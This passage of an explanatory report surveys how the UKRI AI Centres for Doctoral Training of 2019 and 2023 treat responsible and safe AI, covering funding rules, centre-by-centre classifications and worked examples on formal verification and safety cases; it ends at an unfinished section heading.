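# Responsible and safe AI in the UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training, 2019 and 2023

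## What are the UKRI AI training centres, and what did they have to teach about responsible AI?

The UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training are PhD programmes in artificial intelligence at British universities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together the seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, has funded two rounds of them, announcing 16 centres in February 2019 and 12 more in the autumn of 2023. Students at all 28 have to learn something about the ethical and social consequences of research. At a minority of centres, students also do their research on responsible or safe AI. These centres are not easy to distinguish from the rest, because the funder's rules encouraged every bidder to use the same vocabulary.

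A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) admits PhD students in yearly groups and teaches them together, alongside their individual research projects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the member of UKRI that handled the applications in both AI rounds, also funds doctorates in two other main ways, which its *CDT 2018 Call* (2018) compares with CDTs. A Doctoral Training Partnership is a block grant tied by a formula to the university's research income, and the university decides how to spend it within EPSRC's fields. Under Industrial CASE, a company chooses the project and the university. Applicants compete for CDT funding and have to show that the country needs more people with doctorates in a particular area.

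The funder expected each AI centre to admit at least ten students a year for five years, on four-year doctorates, with a pool of 20 to 40 supervisors. Each centre also had to run a formally assessed programme of taught courses. Students on an ordinary British PhD may take hardly any courses, but CDT students have to take them, so a funder that wants students trained in ethics can set part of the course content.

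### The two rounds side by side

The 2019 round began as industrial policy, with UKRI opening the competition against the background of the government's industrial strategy and a review of the British AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, according to UK Solar Physics' *UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training to develop UK’s skills in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). UKRI sometimes dates the round to 2018, when the bidding took place, but the winners were announced on 21 February 2019, the date in the University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI* (2019).

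| | 2019 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | 16 | 12 |
| Universities | 14 | 16 |
| UKRI money | £100 million | £117 million |
| Other contributions | £78 million from project partners, £23 million from universities | £110 million from all partners, in cash or in kind |
| Planned students | about 1,000 | at least 50 per centre, or 600 in all |
| Yearly intakes | five, from 2019–20 | five, from 2024–25 |

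The 2019 figures come from UKRI's page on its existing centres, and the 2023 figures from UKRI's announcement of the winners and its call for bids. The university counts are not directly comparable, because the 14 universities in 2019 all led a centre, while the 16 in 2023 include partners. Only 11 universities led a centre in 2023. Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019) gives a period of five years for the 1,000 students, and UKRI gives eight, presumably because the last of the five intakes needs until the eighth year to finish. EPSRC originally planned for 150 students to start in 2019–20 and 200 in each of the next four years, a total of 950.

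Public money per centre rose from £6.25 million to £9.75 million, not adjusted for inflation. Changes in the funding terms may explain part of the rise. In 2018 the funder would pay no more than the equivalent of 40 students' costs per centre, and at least a fifth of those costs had to come from elsewhere. In 2023 it strongly expected outside contributions but set no minimum.

In both rounds, fewer than half of the AI bids at the final stage won. EPSRC invited 37 to that stage in 2018, according to its *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018), and 16 won. In 2023, 12 won out of the 32 that UKRI (2023) listed with public summaries. One centre is 6% of the 2019 round and 8% of the 2023 round, so a difference of one or two centres between the rounds means little.

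### Responsible research and innovation

Both competitions required centres to teach responsible research and innovation (RRI). RRI means considering the ethical and social consequences of research, with the people it affects, while the research is still taking shape. In the call document for its main CDT competition, EPSRC (2018) described it as a process that promotes "creativity and opportunities for science and innovation that are socially desirable" and in the public interest. EPSRC preferred the name "responsible innovation", to avoid confusion with the European Commission's use of RRI for a broader set of themes. UKRI used both names in 2023, apparently for the same thing.

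EPSRC introduced its own framework, AREA (anticipate, reflect, engage, act), in 2013. Researchers try to anticipate what their work could lead to, reflect on their purposes and assumptions, engage other people in the discussion, and act on what they learn by changing course. One of EPSRC's examples for CDT students fits the four verbs fairly well. A student who develops a new data-mining method might anticipate that somebody will apply it in a different setting where it threatens data protection. On reflection, the student might see that the project had assumed one harmless use. If other researchers will have to deal with the problem later, the student needs to engage them early. Acting could mean designing the problem out or, where that is impossible, changing how the team publishes and licenses the method.

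EPSRC's other examples range from the electricity an algorithm uses to the effect of a new robot on jobs. RRI is therefore much wider than research ethics in the sense of consent forms and animal licences, and EPSRC told applicants in June 2018 that "RI is not just about ethics". It is also wider than safety, and a good RRI course may never cover safety at all.

### What the 2018 competition required

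The AI strand of the 2018 competition had its own call document, which no longer seems to be available, but its rules on responsible innovation can be reconstructed from those of a much larger competition that EPSRC ran alongside it. The larger competition was for 90 to 120 centres across engineering and the physical sciences, and EPSRC told applicants that it was delivering the two "as one call". Under the notice that UK Solar Physics reposted, AI bidders also had to meet the conditions of the larger competition, with one exception about which academic fields a bid could cover.

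Under those conditions, EPSRC required every proposal to include training in responsible innovation, but did not make it one of the criteria for judging proposals. Staff first checked each proposal against a short list of minimum requirements, which also covered matters such as the number of students and the share of outside money. A proposal without the training faced rejection before any reviewer saw it. Reviewers and interview panels then judged the remaining proposals on six criteria: the training approach, national importance, partnerships, equality and diversity, management, and value for money. A strong programme in responsible innovation might still have helped a bid under "training approach", but panels did not have to look for one. Equality and diversity, by contrast, had its own criterion and a compulsory two-page plan.

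EPSRC wanted students to learn about responsible innovation in general and about issues specific to their centre's science, and it wanted centres to show that they had committed resources to this. It did not set an amount of training, but asked for a "proportionate response" to the centre's topic. It listed one-day workshops in responsible innovation among the training costs a centre could claim, which suggests that a small amount could be enough.

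UKRI also signalled to AI bidders that the implications of AI were in scope. It invited bids on training needs in "the development, applications and implications" of AI, and created a priority area called "Applications and Implications of Artificial Intelligence". The exception about academic fields applied to this priority, so a bid did not need to contain any of EPSRC's own science. This allowed for centres with a large share of law, policy or social science. The Economic and Social Research Council's *Competition for Studentships in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed the council's own applicants to the same priority and noted that several of its themes were directly relevant to the social sciences. Without the lost document, it is uncertain how much of the priority's text concerned ethics, but the title gives equal weight to studying AI's effects on society and to using AI.

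### What the 2023 competition required

UKRI kept the compulsory training in 2023. In slides for applicants that January, UKRI (2023) stated that the assessed taught programme "must include responsible innovation". Its written guidance on responsible innovation for applicants to AI and other CDTs (UKRI, 2023) kept the two headings that EPSRC had used in 2018, one for student projects and one for the centre as a whole. UKRI made two additions, naming responsible AI as a research priority and requiring every bidder to write a page about it.

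Each bid had to address at least one of seven priority areas. Six were fields in which to apply AI: science and research, health, environment and energy, agriculture and food, defence and security, and the creative industries. The seventh was "responsible and trustworthy AI". In its call for bids, UKRI justified this area by the need for new research into approaches that are "secure, safe, reliable" and that people can understand, trust, and investigate when they fail. Students in this area were to gain technical knowledge and an understanding of fairness, bias and ethics.

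Bidders for every priority area had to explain, on a page titled "Approach to responsible AI", how they would train their students in the subject. UKRI gave fairness, inclusivity, privacy, reliability, transparency and accountability as example topics, and bidders could add others. Safety is not among the six, although it features in the description of the priority area. Reliability comes closest, and the other five mostly concern how a system treats people and who is responsible for it. UKRI expected all students to leave with a "strong grounding" in such matters, but when an applicant asked how many hours or credits of taught coursework a centre should provide, UKRI (2023) left bidders to propose and justify their own arrangements. Centres could write their own courses, buy them from another provider or share them.

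RRI training counted for little in the judging. The panels that assessed full proposals used five equally weighted criteria: the quality of the student training experience, the research training environment, added value, inclusive research culture, and resources and management. RRI training was one of four items under the student training experience, beside the approach to cohorts, the coursework, and students' personal and professional development. UKRI set no weights within that criterion, but if a panel had counted the four items equally, RRI training would have made up a twentieth of the total. At the earlier outline stage, where UKRI cut the field to 32, the criteria did not include RRI. The page limits in UKRI's (2023) slides for the finalists also gave responsible AI little space, with ten pages for the main case, two for equality and diversity, and one for responsible AI.

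This still gave the training slightly more weight than in 2018, because panels now had an item to score. But UKRI did not repeat in its call the explicit threat to reject any bid without the training. Overall, the pressure on an ordinary centre, such as one in health or agriculture, probably changed little. The change was larger for a team that wanted to study responsible AI for its own sake, because it could now bid under a heading that described its work.

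### Research subject or compulsory training

UKRI itself distinguished between those two kinds of centre. In January 2023, an applicant asked why it called responsible and trustworthy AI a "research-focused" priority when all the areas involved research. UKRI answered that it wanted to separate the priority from the responsible innovation training that all CDT students should receive, so teaching students ethics was not enough for a centre to claim the priority area.

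Some bidders seem to have used the label "responsible AI" without explaining what they meant by it. After the outline stage, the UKRI panel's general feedback told teams with a responsible AI bid to describe their understanding of the area and specify which parts of it they would teach. UKRI had agreed that responsible AI could cut across health, the environment and other fields, so a centre might belong to both responsible AI and one of those fields.

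Two of the levels for comparing centres follow from UKRI's distinction. Safety or responsibility is a centre's *subject* when students write their theses about it, and a *requirement* when it appears only in the compulsory training. Many centres fall between these two levels, with responsibility as a visible *strand* of a programme that is mainly about something else, such as speech technology or medical diagnosis.

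A centre's title, public summary, taught modules and staff roles all help to place it in a strand. The title is the plainest evidence, as with the University of Bath's Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI. The public summary shows whether the research matches the title. Taught modules are weaker evidence. The University of Edinburgh's *Responsible Research and Innovation* page, for instance, lists a compulsory second-year course in AI ethics case studies. That is a substantial commitment compared with a one-day workshop, but the funder required such training at every centre, so the course on its own shows only that the centre met the requirement. Staff roles can help decide which strand a centre belongs to when the other evidence is unclear. When the University of Bristol announced its 2019 centre, it made responsibility a theme throughout the training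 and linked a law professor to the work.

UKRI publishes a summary of each winning bid and the names of the people and partners involved. The main case and the page on responsible AI would be better evidence, but UKRI keeps them confidential. Teams wrote the summaries to win funding before any students had enrolled, so the summaries are a fair guide to what a centre planned to do but poor evidence of what its students learned.

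### Three things "safe AI" can mean

Two centres that specialise in safety can have little in common, because "safe AI" covers at least three kinds of work.

Safety assurance is the engineering discipline of producing evidence that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use, such as a delivery robot on a hospital ward. Practitioners list what could go wrong, decide how much risk is tolerable, and collect test results and operating records to support the safety claim. They continue this work after the system enters service, because the ward or the software may change. One 2023 centre, at York, has "lifelong safety assurance" in its title.

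Researchers who seek formal guarantees describe a system mathematically, state a property it must never violate, and prove that no input can make it do so. This suits symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or models that people can inspect. For example, researchers might prove that a scheduling program will never send two trains onto the same stretch of track at once. The guarantee holds only if the description is accurate, so trains could still collide if the map of the track is wrong.

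Frontier AI safety deals with severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Its questions include whether a model has dangerous capabilities, whether somebody could misuse it to build a weapon, and whether people could lose control of it. The methods of the other two fields only partly apply. An assurance argument starts from a system's stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single stated use. A proof requires an exact definition of safe behaviour, which is very hard to write for a system that will attempt almost any task.

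UKRI's phrase "secure, safe, reliable" could describe any of the three, so a bidder in 2023 could fully meet the wording of the priority area with work on warehouse robots, without studying the models that worried the governments at Bletchley Park.

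## Which 2019 centres made safety or responsibility their subject?

Two of the 16 centres in the 2019 round made safety or responsibility their research subject. King's College London and Imperial College London ran one on safe and trusted AI, and the University of Bath ran one on accountable, responsible and transparent AI. Responsibility was also a visible part of the University of Bristol's centre on interactive AI. The other 13 centres had different subjects, from medical diagnosis to music, and probably taught responsible innovation mainly because the funder required it.

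There is little evidence about those 13. UKRI's list of centres gives their titles and leaders but nothing about ethics training. Slightly more information is available for four of them. The Swansea-led centre works on particle physics, astronomy, health and computing, according to University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At Cambridge's centre on environmental risks, a student profile in AI4ER CDT's *2023 Cohort (MRes)* describes an interest in using AI for ecology. Edinburgh led two centres, and its compulsory AI ethics course may belong to either, since the course page does not name the centre.

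The remaining nine centres are classified by title alone. More detail could show that some have a strand on safety or responsibility, since a medical centre, for instance, might teach a great deal of ethics. It probably would not reveal another centre devoted to either subject, because a team with that focus had little reason to leave it out of the title.

| Centre | Lead university | Level | Evidence |
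|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI | King's College London | Subject | Title, research programme, most student projects |
| Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI | Bath | Subject | Title, taught programme, about a third of student projects |
| Interactive AI | Bristol | Strand | Taught unit, named staff lead, few student projects |
| Natural Language Processing | Edinburgh | Requirement | Title, possibly a compulsory ethics course |
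| Biomedical AI | Edinburgh | Requirement | Title, possibly a compulsory ethics course |
| AI, Machine Learning and Advanced Computing | Swansea | Requirement | Title, research topics |
| AI for the Study of Environmental Risks | Cambridge | Requirement | Title, one student profile |
| Foundational AI | UCL | Requirement | Title only |
| AI Enabled Healthcare Systems | UCL | Requirement | Title only |
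| AI for Healthcare | Imperial | Requirement | Title only |
| AI for Medical Diagnosis and Care | Leeds | Requirement | Title only |
| Environmental Intelligence | Exeter | Requirement | Title only |
| AI and Music | Queen Mary | Requirement | Title only |
| Speech and Language Technologies | Sheffield | Requirement | Title only |
| Machine Intelligence for Nano-Electronic Devices | Southampton | Requirement | Title only |
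| Socially Intelligent Artificial Agents | Glasgow | Requirement | Title only |

### Safe and Trusted AI at King's and Imperial

King's College London's announcement of its Safe and Trusted AI centre, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), defines a system as safe if "some assurance can be provided" about its behaviour, and as trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions and the reasons for them. An early King's flyer, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, ties the assurance to the correctness of the behaviour. This is a fairly narrow idea of safety, because a system can behave exactly as its designers specified and still do harm if they specified the wrong thing.

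The definition of "trusted" had a different weakness, because people can have confidence in a system that does not deserve it. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI has since amended the wording. Its *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI* uses "trustworthy" instead and requires the average user's confidence to be "well-placed".

The founders chose to pursue both goals through symbolic AI, which they then called "model-based". In the flyer, they named self-driving vehicles and image recognition as fields where AI might be unsafe because nobody had enough assurance about how it would behave. Even accurate systems often could not explain their decisions, picked up bias from their data, or confused their own engineers. Engineers can check a symbolic system's explicit rules mathematically, which helps with safety, and the system can use those rules to explain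 a decision, which helps with trust. The choice was also practical because King's and Imperial already had well-known researchers in logic, automated planning, verification and computational argumentation (the use of structured arguments for and against a conclusion).

An invented example shows what checking an explicit model can achieve. A robot inspects a tunnel and has to get back to its charger. Its battery holds ten units, and each metre of travel uses one. When the robot has *b* units left and is *x* metres from the charger, it goes one metre further out if *b* ≥ *x* + 2. Otherwise it comes one metre back, or recharges fully if it is already at the charger. The engineers want to prove that the robot can always get back to the charger, which means that *b* ≥ *x* at every step.

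At the charger, *x* is zero, so the property holds. Suppose it holds at some later point. If the robot moves out, the rule guarantees that *b* was at least *x* + 2, so the charge after the move is at least *x* + 1, which is the new distance. If the robot moves back, charge and distance both fall by one, so the property still holds. It therefore holds on every journey, including untested ones.

Suppose that an engineer had typed *b* ≥ *x* + 1 by mistake. With a new battery, the robot would always get home, because charge and distance each change by one at every step, so their sum stays even and the charge can never exceed the distance by exactly one. Any number of tests with a new battery would therefore miss the error. When the battery ages and holds only nine units, the robot reaches four metres with five units left, goes one metre further, and has four units for a five-metre return. The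 proof would have failed at once, and the engineer would have seen where the mistake was.

A neural network that estimates the distance from a camera picture cannot be treated the same way. The team can test it on thousands of pictures, but a proof would need a definition of every picture that shows a charger five metres away, and nobody knows how to write one. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Guy Katz say in Imperial College London's *Neural network verification* that without a clear specification, it is hard to guarantee that a network has no bugs. Researchers can prove narrower properties, for example that slightly brightening a particular picture will not change the answer, but such a proof does not show that the original answer was right.

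The main argument against symbolic AI is that somebody has to write the model. This is easy for a battery but very hard for recognising a pedestrian or holding a conversation, so developers turned to networks that learn from data. Symbolic AI's guarantees are strongest in settings where developers least need learning.

Alongside this technical work, the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme* lists interdisciplinary training in responsible research and innovation for AI, as well as training in the philosophy and ethics of AI, public engagement, and diversity and inclusion. Students also take part in a group project and a hackathon with companies. The list gives no hours or assessment methods, so it is unclear how much time students spend on philosophy and ethics. In King's College London's *Reimagining AI futures*, Elizabeth Black, who now directs the centre, argues for combining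 technical work with ethics because technical fixes depend on knowing what makes a good explanation and which values matter to people. Two students also ran a reading group on AI ethics on their own initiative.

### How the symbolic approach fared

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, came to dominate AI during these students' doctorates. The 14 students in the fourth intake joined the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2022) weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

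By then the students were studying neural networks. Imperial College London's *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with* describes two options for researchers who worry about such networks. They can develop very different kinds of system, or they can try to understand and verify the networks already in use. Publicity for the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI emphasised explicit models, but many of its students took the second approach. The centre summarises 11 projects from the 2019 intake, three of which concern neural networks. One student set out to verify networks, another to describe their behaviour with logical rules, and a third to combine them with symbolic AI. The centre's first graduate, Patrick Henriksen, wrote a thesis called "Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair".

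Language models appeared later and more gradually. None of the 11 summaries from 2019 or the ten from the 2021 intake mentions them. They appear in one of seven from the 2023 intake and three of 12 from the 2024 intake, which came after the five intakes King's originally announced.

These counts probably understate the change, because some students moved to language models after writing their summaries. Shahin Honarvar, from the 2021 intake, described a project on testing machine learning in general, but the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI later reported Honarvar's paper on testing language models that write code. Another student, Shuyin Ouyang, co-wrote a study of how ChatGPT's output varies when the request stays the same. Judging by their titles, both papers measure how models behave rather than prove how they will behave. At the centre's 2024 retreat, students ran a workshop on language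 models as decision makers.

Symbolic methods continued mostly in combination with neural networks. One student pairs language models with formal structures for representing arguments. Another uses knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links, to compensate for language models' inconsistency. A third uses temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, to block unsafe actions by a system that learns through trial and error. Much as with the tunnel robot, a learned system chooses actions and a checked rule stops the dangerous ones.

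The founders were right that a lack of assurance would remain a problem, but symbolic AI became one way of checking or constraining neural networks rather than the alternative to them that the founders' publicity suggested. No project summary describes an attempt to prove that a general-purpose language model is safe as a whole. King's College London seems to have broadened its approach. Its newer doctoral programme, *STaR-AI*, which shares a name with its 2023 renewal bid to UKRI, draws on law and digital humanities as well as informatics. Verification is one of several topics in the programme, and there is no mention of symbolic AI.

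Some students were also working on questions close to frontier safety well before the Bletchley summit. Two of the 11 projects from 2019 were about value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022) records that five of the centre's students and a colleague from UCL organised a workshop in London in November 2022, with 39 research posters. The workshop's prize money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, according to Imperial College London's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022).

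### Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI at Bath

The University of Bath's centre, ART-AI, aimed to bring together people from different disciplines rather than commit to any one technique. The university planned to recruit at least 60 students, including AI specialists, engineers, social scientists and people with a background in policy. More than 30 partners joined, including Rolls-Royce, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England. The director, Eamonn O'Neill, wanted to produce "specialists with perspectives", by which he meant experts in one field who understood enough of the others to judge whether and how to use AI.

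Students spend their first year on a master's programme, with coursework and examinations, and need an overall mark of 60% to continue to the research phase. They take specialist courses in their home discipline and introductory ones in the other two, so a computer scientist has to study some social science. ART-AI also lists four compulsory units: humans and intelligent machines, an "AI challenge", preparation for interdisciplinary research, and a report that develops the thesis topic. The report is by far the largest of the units with published sizes, at 30 credits compared with six for a normal unit in the University of Bath's *Department of Computer Science Programme Catalogue 2023/4* (2023).

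Every student encounters ethics in the unit on humans and intelligent machines. The unit takes a notional 120 hours, according to University of Bath's *CM50272*, and in 2021–22 students wrote two essays of about 2,000 words each for it. This is far more than the one-day workshop that EPSRC's rules seemed to allow. But "ethics and safety of machine intelligence" is only one of seven example topics, which also include cyborgs and robots for people with disabilities. An optional unit treats AI as a social and political practice. Bath's compulsory teaching is therefore more certain to give students a mixture of disciplines than a large amount of ethics.

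The students' research is similarly mixed. Of the 61 students from the 2019 to 2023 intakes in ART-AI's *Our Students*, about 21 have project titles on the centre's subject, even counting generously to include explanation, fairness, safety, regulation and the effects of AI on people. One project compares regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Others are about algorithmic auditing, bias in how people take advice from AI, and whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, works as an alignment technique. The other 40 or so include projects on prosthetic arms, brain–computer interfaces, chemical reactions and unexploded bombs.

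All ten project summaries from the 2021 intake at King's and Imperial concern safety, explanation, fairness or human values in some way. Bath's project titles show this focus clearly less often, though a title may not reveal a responsible approach, since a student who designs a prosthetic arm may think hard about the person who will wear it. Bath's centre belongs at the top level because of its stated purpose and its teaching, but for many of its students responsibility was closer to a strand than to the main subject.

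### Where responsibility was a strand or a requirement

Bristol's centre trained students to build systems that interact well with people. The University of Bristol's *Foundation Year* lists "Responsible AI" as one of the five core foundations of the first year, alongside data-driven AI and human-AI interaction. The Responsible AI unit covers fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and trustworthiness, as well as the relevant law and regulation. Its case studies come, where possible, from the PhD projects of earlier intakes or other doctoral students in the school. Andrew Charlesworth, the law professor linked to the centre at its launch, is the management team's lead for responsible AI. Bristol's description does not include the unit's length or assessment method.

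Students who already have a thesis in mind at the end of the first year also write a report on its feasibility, social impact and ethical issues. Few chose responsibility as their thesis topic, however. By the same count as for Bath, it features in about three of the 32 titles in University of Bristol's *PhD Projects*: one on ideas of responsible AI, one on avoiding catastrophic events by imitating careful experts, and one on interpretable climate modelling. The other titles cover a wide range of topics, including great apes and galaxies.

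Edinburgh's compulsory ethics course comes in the second year, after most students have settled on a project. This gives them a real case to think about, but Bristol's earlier timing suits responsible innovation better because a project is easier to change before it starts.

Much less is known about the centres at the lowest level. UCL's Foundational AI and AI Enabled Healthcare Systems and Queen Mary's AI and Music all had to provide training in responsible innovation, but UKRI's list gives no module, length or form of assessment for any of them, so their students may have taken a full unit or attended a one-day workshop. The content would presumably differ a great deal between centres. Healthcare students need to understand patient data and clinical risk whatever the funder requires, and a music centre could usefully teach copyright and the effect of generated music on musicians' incomes.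 Content is hardest to choose for Foundational AI, because a new learning algorithm may have no particular use yet and its inventor can only guess who it will affect.

### Whether the training works

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the responsible-innovation training at the 2019 AI centres changed how students do research. The public evidence consists of theses and individual careers. Bath has announced at least 19 doctorates in two round-ups of graduates and, judging by their titles, about eight of the theses concern responsibility or safety. One presents a way to align AI decisions with human values by combining neural and symbolic methods. These theses show that the centre trained some specialists, but not whether the training led other graduates to build prosthetic arms or naval decision aids more responsibly.

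Information about careers is mostly anecdotal. O'Neill wrote in the ART-AI annual report for 2024–25 that graduates were succeeding in industry and academia, but this doesn't show how many work on responsible AI. Richard Willis, from the King's and Imperial centre, went on to a postdoctoral project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Another student from the centre won a fellowship in European policy. These examples are encouraging but may not be typical, because centres tend to publicise their successes.

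*Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community* (Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley, 2026) is the most recent study of these skills, and it covers a much wider group than the doctoral centres' students. Drawing on interviews, consultations and workshops, it found gaps in basic AI literacy, in applying AI within particular disciplines, and in using it responsibly and ethically. It also described training as fragmented and recommended stronger guidance on responsible AI. These findings cannot show whether the doctoral centres failed, because most of the community never attended one. A better test would give students at these centres and other AI doctoral students the same realistic dilemma before and after the training, and compare what each group noticed and changed.

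## Which 2023 centres made safety or responsibility their subject?

Four of the 12 centres in the 2023 round made safety or responsibility their research subject. They work on keeping AI systems safe throughout their working lives (led by the University of York), responsible language technology (University of Edinburgh), dependable robots (Heriot-Watt University) and designing AI with citizens (Northumbria University). Responsibility was a visible part of six other centres, and the remaining two may have covered it only in compulsory training.

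UKRI (2023) published summaries of all 32 bids that reached the final stage, and six of the winners have since described their training in more detail. Most of the 2019 centres could be classified only by title, so the larger number of strands in 2023 partly reflects better information.

| Centre | Lead university | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems (SAINTS) | York | Subject | Title, research themes, taught programme |
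| Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world NLP | Edinburgh | Subject | Title, aims, course on responsible language technology |
| Dependable and Deployable AI for Robotics (D2AIR) | Heriot-Watt | Subject | Title, research themes, compulsory courses |
| Citizen-Centred AI | Northumbria | Subject | Title, aims, training in regulation and governance |
| Biomedical Innovation | Edinburgh | Strand | Ethics modules, students' own case studies |
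| Practice-Oriented AI | Bristol | Strand | Part of a core module, staff statements |
| Digital Healthcare | Imperial | Strand | Bid summary only: ethical and legal demands of healthcare |
| Sustainable agri-food systems (SUSTAIN) | Lincoln | Strand | Bid summary only: explainable AI, students' carbon budgets |
| AI for Sustainability | Southampton | Strand | Bid summary only: research on AI's own footprint |
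| AI for Digital Media Inclusion | Surrey | Strand | Bid summary only: inclusive design |
| Decision Making for Complex Systems | Manchester | Requirement | Bid summary only: one sentence |
| AI for the Environment (Intelligent Earth) | Oxford | Requirement | Bid summary only: no mention |

### Lifelong safety at York

A safety case is a document in which engineers set out the argument and evidence that a system is safe. Traditionally, it has to satisfy a regulator or operator before the system enters service. The York team's premise is that a one-time safety case cannot cover AI that changes afterwards. Developers may retrain the software or let it keep learning. Users also adapt their behaviour, and organisations rewrite their procedures.

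The team's bid gave a cancer-screening service as an example. The service would have to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge without endangering patients or worsening racial and social inequalities in health. Invented figures show how a safety case for such a service could fail.

Suppose that the software misses 10% of cancers, and that a radiologist who reads every scan catches 60% of those. The service then misses 4% of cancers, which is within the 5% limit set in its safety case. After a good first year, the hospital saves time by asking radiologists to read only the scans that the software flags. Radiologists no longer see the cancers the software misses, so the service misses 10%, twice the limit, although the software hasn't changed.

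The developer then retrains the software on scans from another region, and its overall miss rate falls from 10% to 8%. But the software might now miss 6% of cancers in most patients and 26% in a minority group that accounts for a tenth of all cases (0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 26% = 8%). A hospital that checked only the average would approve an update that more than doubled that group's risk of a missed cancer.

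SAINTS students study how to prevent such failures. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* describes research that includes safe retraining, monitoring and "dynamic safety cases", which engineers revise as a system and its surroundings change. In the screening example, the hospital might record who reads each scan, track missed cancers by patient group, and hold a review if either changed too much. But doctors may not discover a missed cancer until symptoms appear, perhaps years later, so monitoring cannot replace testing before each change. Students can also study how people and AI systems hand control to each other, and how to keep human oversight effective as the systems do more on their own.

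Many of these questions are not technical. Sociologists could help find out whether radiologists keep checking the software's results, and lawyers would have to work out who is liable for a missed cancer. York therefore recruits from law, philosophy, sociology, economics and health sciences as well as computer science, engineering and mathematics. All students need basic programming skills, and York runs a boot camp for those without them.

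SAINTS plans to train 60 researchers, about 12 a year, and the first group started in September 2024. According to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, taught courses and teamwork take up a significant part of the first six months, and students are assessed in groups and individually. York calls SAINTS the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme "focused solely on the safety of artificial intelligence". The claim depends heavily on the word "solely", because King's and Imperial had been training students in safe AI since 2019.

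More than 30 partners, including companies and regulators, support the centre, and some host students on placements. One partner, the air traffic control company NATS, explained in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that its systems need approval and continual assessment. The centre's director, Ibrahim Habli, argues in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* that existing safety methods give the UK a head start, so "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". But he also wants to establish a foundation for a "safety science for AI", which suggests that existing methods are only a starting point.

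SAINTS also trains its safety specialists in responsible AI. Jennifer Chubb, from York's sociology department, coordinates this training and helps students with "action plans" for responsible AI and written reflections on their placements. The plans are meant to ensure that safety research serves the public and responds to the people it affects. In the University of York's *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb*, she does not explain what a plan has to contain or whether anyone marks it.

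In the same interview, Chubb suggests that before introducing AI into a new area, people should "pause and ask if we need to use it at all". A safety engineer might never ask this, because work on a safety case usually begins after somebody has decided to build the system. This is a good reason to teach responsible AI even at a centre devoted to safety.

### Language technology, robots and citizens

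Edinburgh's centre deals with natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI behind chatbots and voice assistants. Its team uses "responsible" mainly to mean that these systems should treat people fairly and leave them in control. In the bid, the team raised concerns about the ethics of language data, biased models and the loss of human agency. The director, John Vines, told Design Informatics, the Edinburgh institute that leads the centre, that developers had so far imposed AI on the public rather than designed it with them. Students therefore learn how to involve users from the earliest stages of design. Edinburgh Law School (2023), which co-leads the centre, adds privacy, copyright and human rights.

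The bid also promised systems "trusted by society". Like King's original definition of "trusted", this phrase leaves out whether the systems deserve that trust.

Edinburgh teaches responsibility in a separate course, described in the University of Edinburgh's *NLP-CS*. Students first lead seminars that draw on their first-year courses. Each then analyses a case from one of the centre's partners, on a topic such as workplace effects, copyright or political manipulation. Students are assessed on the seminar presentation and a report on the case. In slides from 2025, the university described the cases as audits of real AI systems. The partners named in the bid include Google, Meta and Amazon. They could give students access to important products, but a company that chooses the case can avoid the most troublesome ones.

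At D2AIR, which Heriot-Watt runs with Edinburgh, the emphasis is on robots that work safely around people and on evidence that they do. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Dependable and Deployable AI* describes two compulsory first-year courses that cover four topics:

- requirements and specifications
- verification and validation
- concept development and responsible innovation
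- integration and testing

Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who has written about how hard it is to verify neural networks without a clear specification, was on the bid team. Every D2AIR student is trained in requirements and specifications. Responsible innovation is a smaller part of the training. The two courses are worth 60 of the year's 180 credits, so if the four topics count equally, responsible innovation shares 15 credits with concept development.

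The pairing with concept development makes sense because one aim of the second course, according to the University of Edinburgh's *D2AIR*, is to show students how to bring responsible innovation into the design stage. A student designing a robot to help older people at home could ask them whether they would accept a camera in the bathroom, and choose a different sensor if they would not. The centre also planned to let students test robots in realistic settings, including accessible living quarters, farmland and an artificial moonscape.

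Northumbria's centre has the weakest claim to the top level. In its bid, the team argued that the debate about AI had concentrated on businesses and governments, and that citizens should become "co-designers". This closely matches the "engage" step in EPSRC's framework for responsible innovation. Possible research topics include welfare, migration, democracy and employment. The team also wanted its work to respond to poverty and digital exclusion in the North East of England. Northumbria University's *Citizen-Centred Artificial Intelligence* describes training in regulation and governance, as well as community placements.

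Northumbria's bid summary does not discuss how to test or prove that a system is safe. Local people who help to design a chatbot that advises on benefits may make it fairer and easier to use, but somebody still has to measure how often it gives the wrong advice. Northumbria therefore specialises in responsibility rather than safety, and a stricter definition of the top level would exclude it.

### Strands and bare mentions

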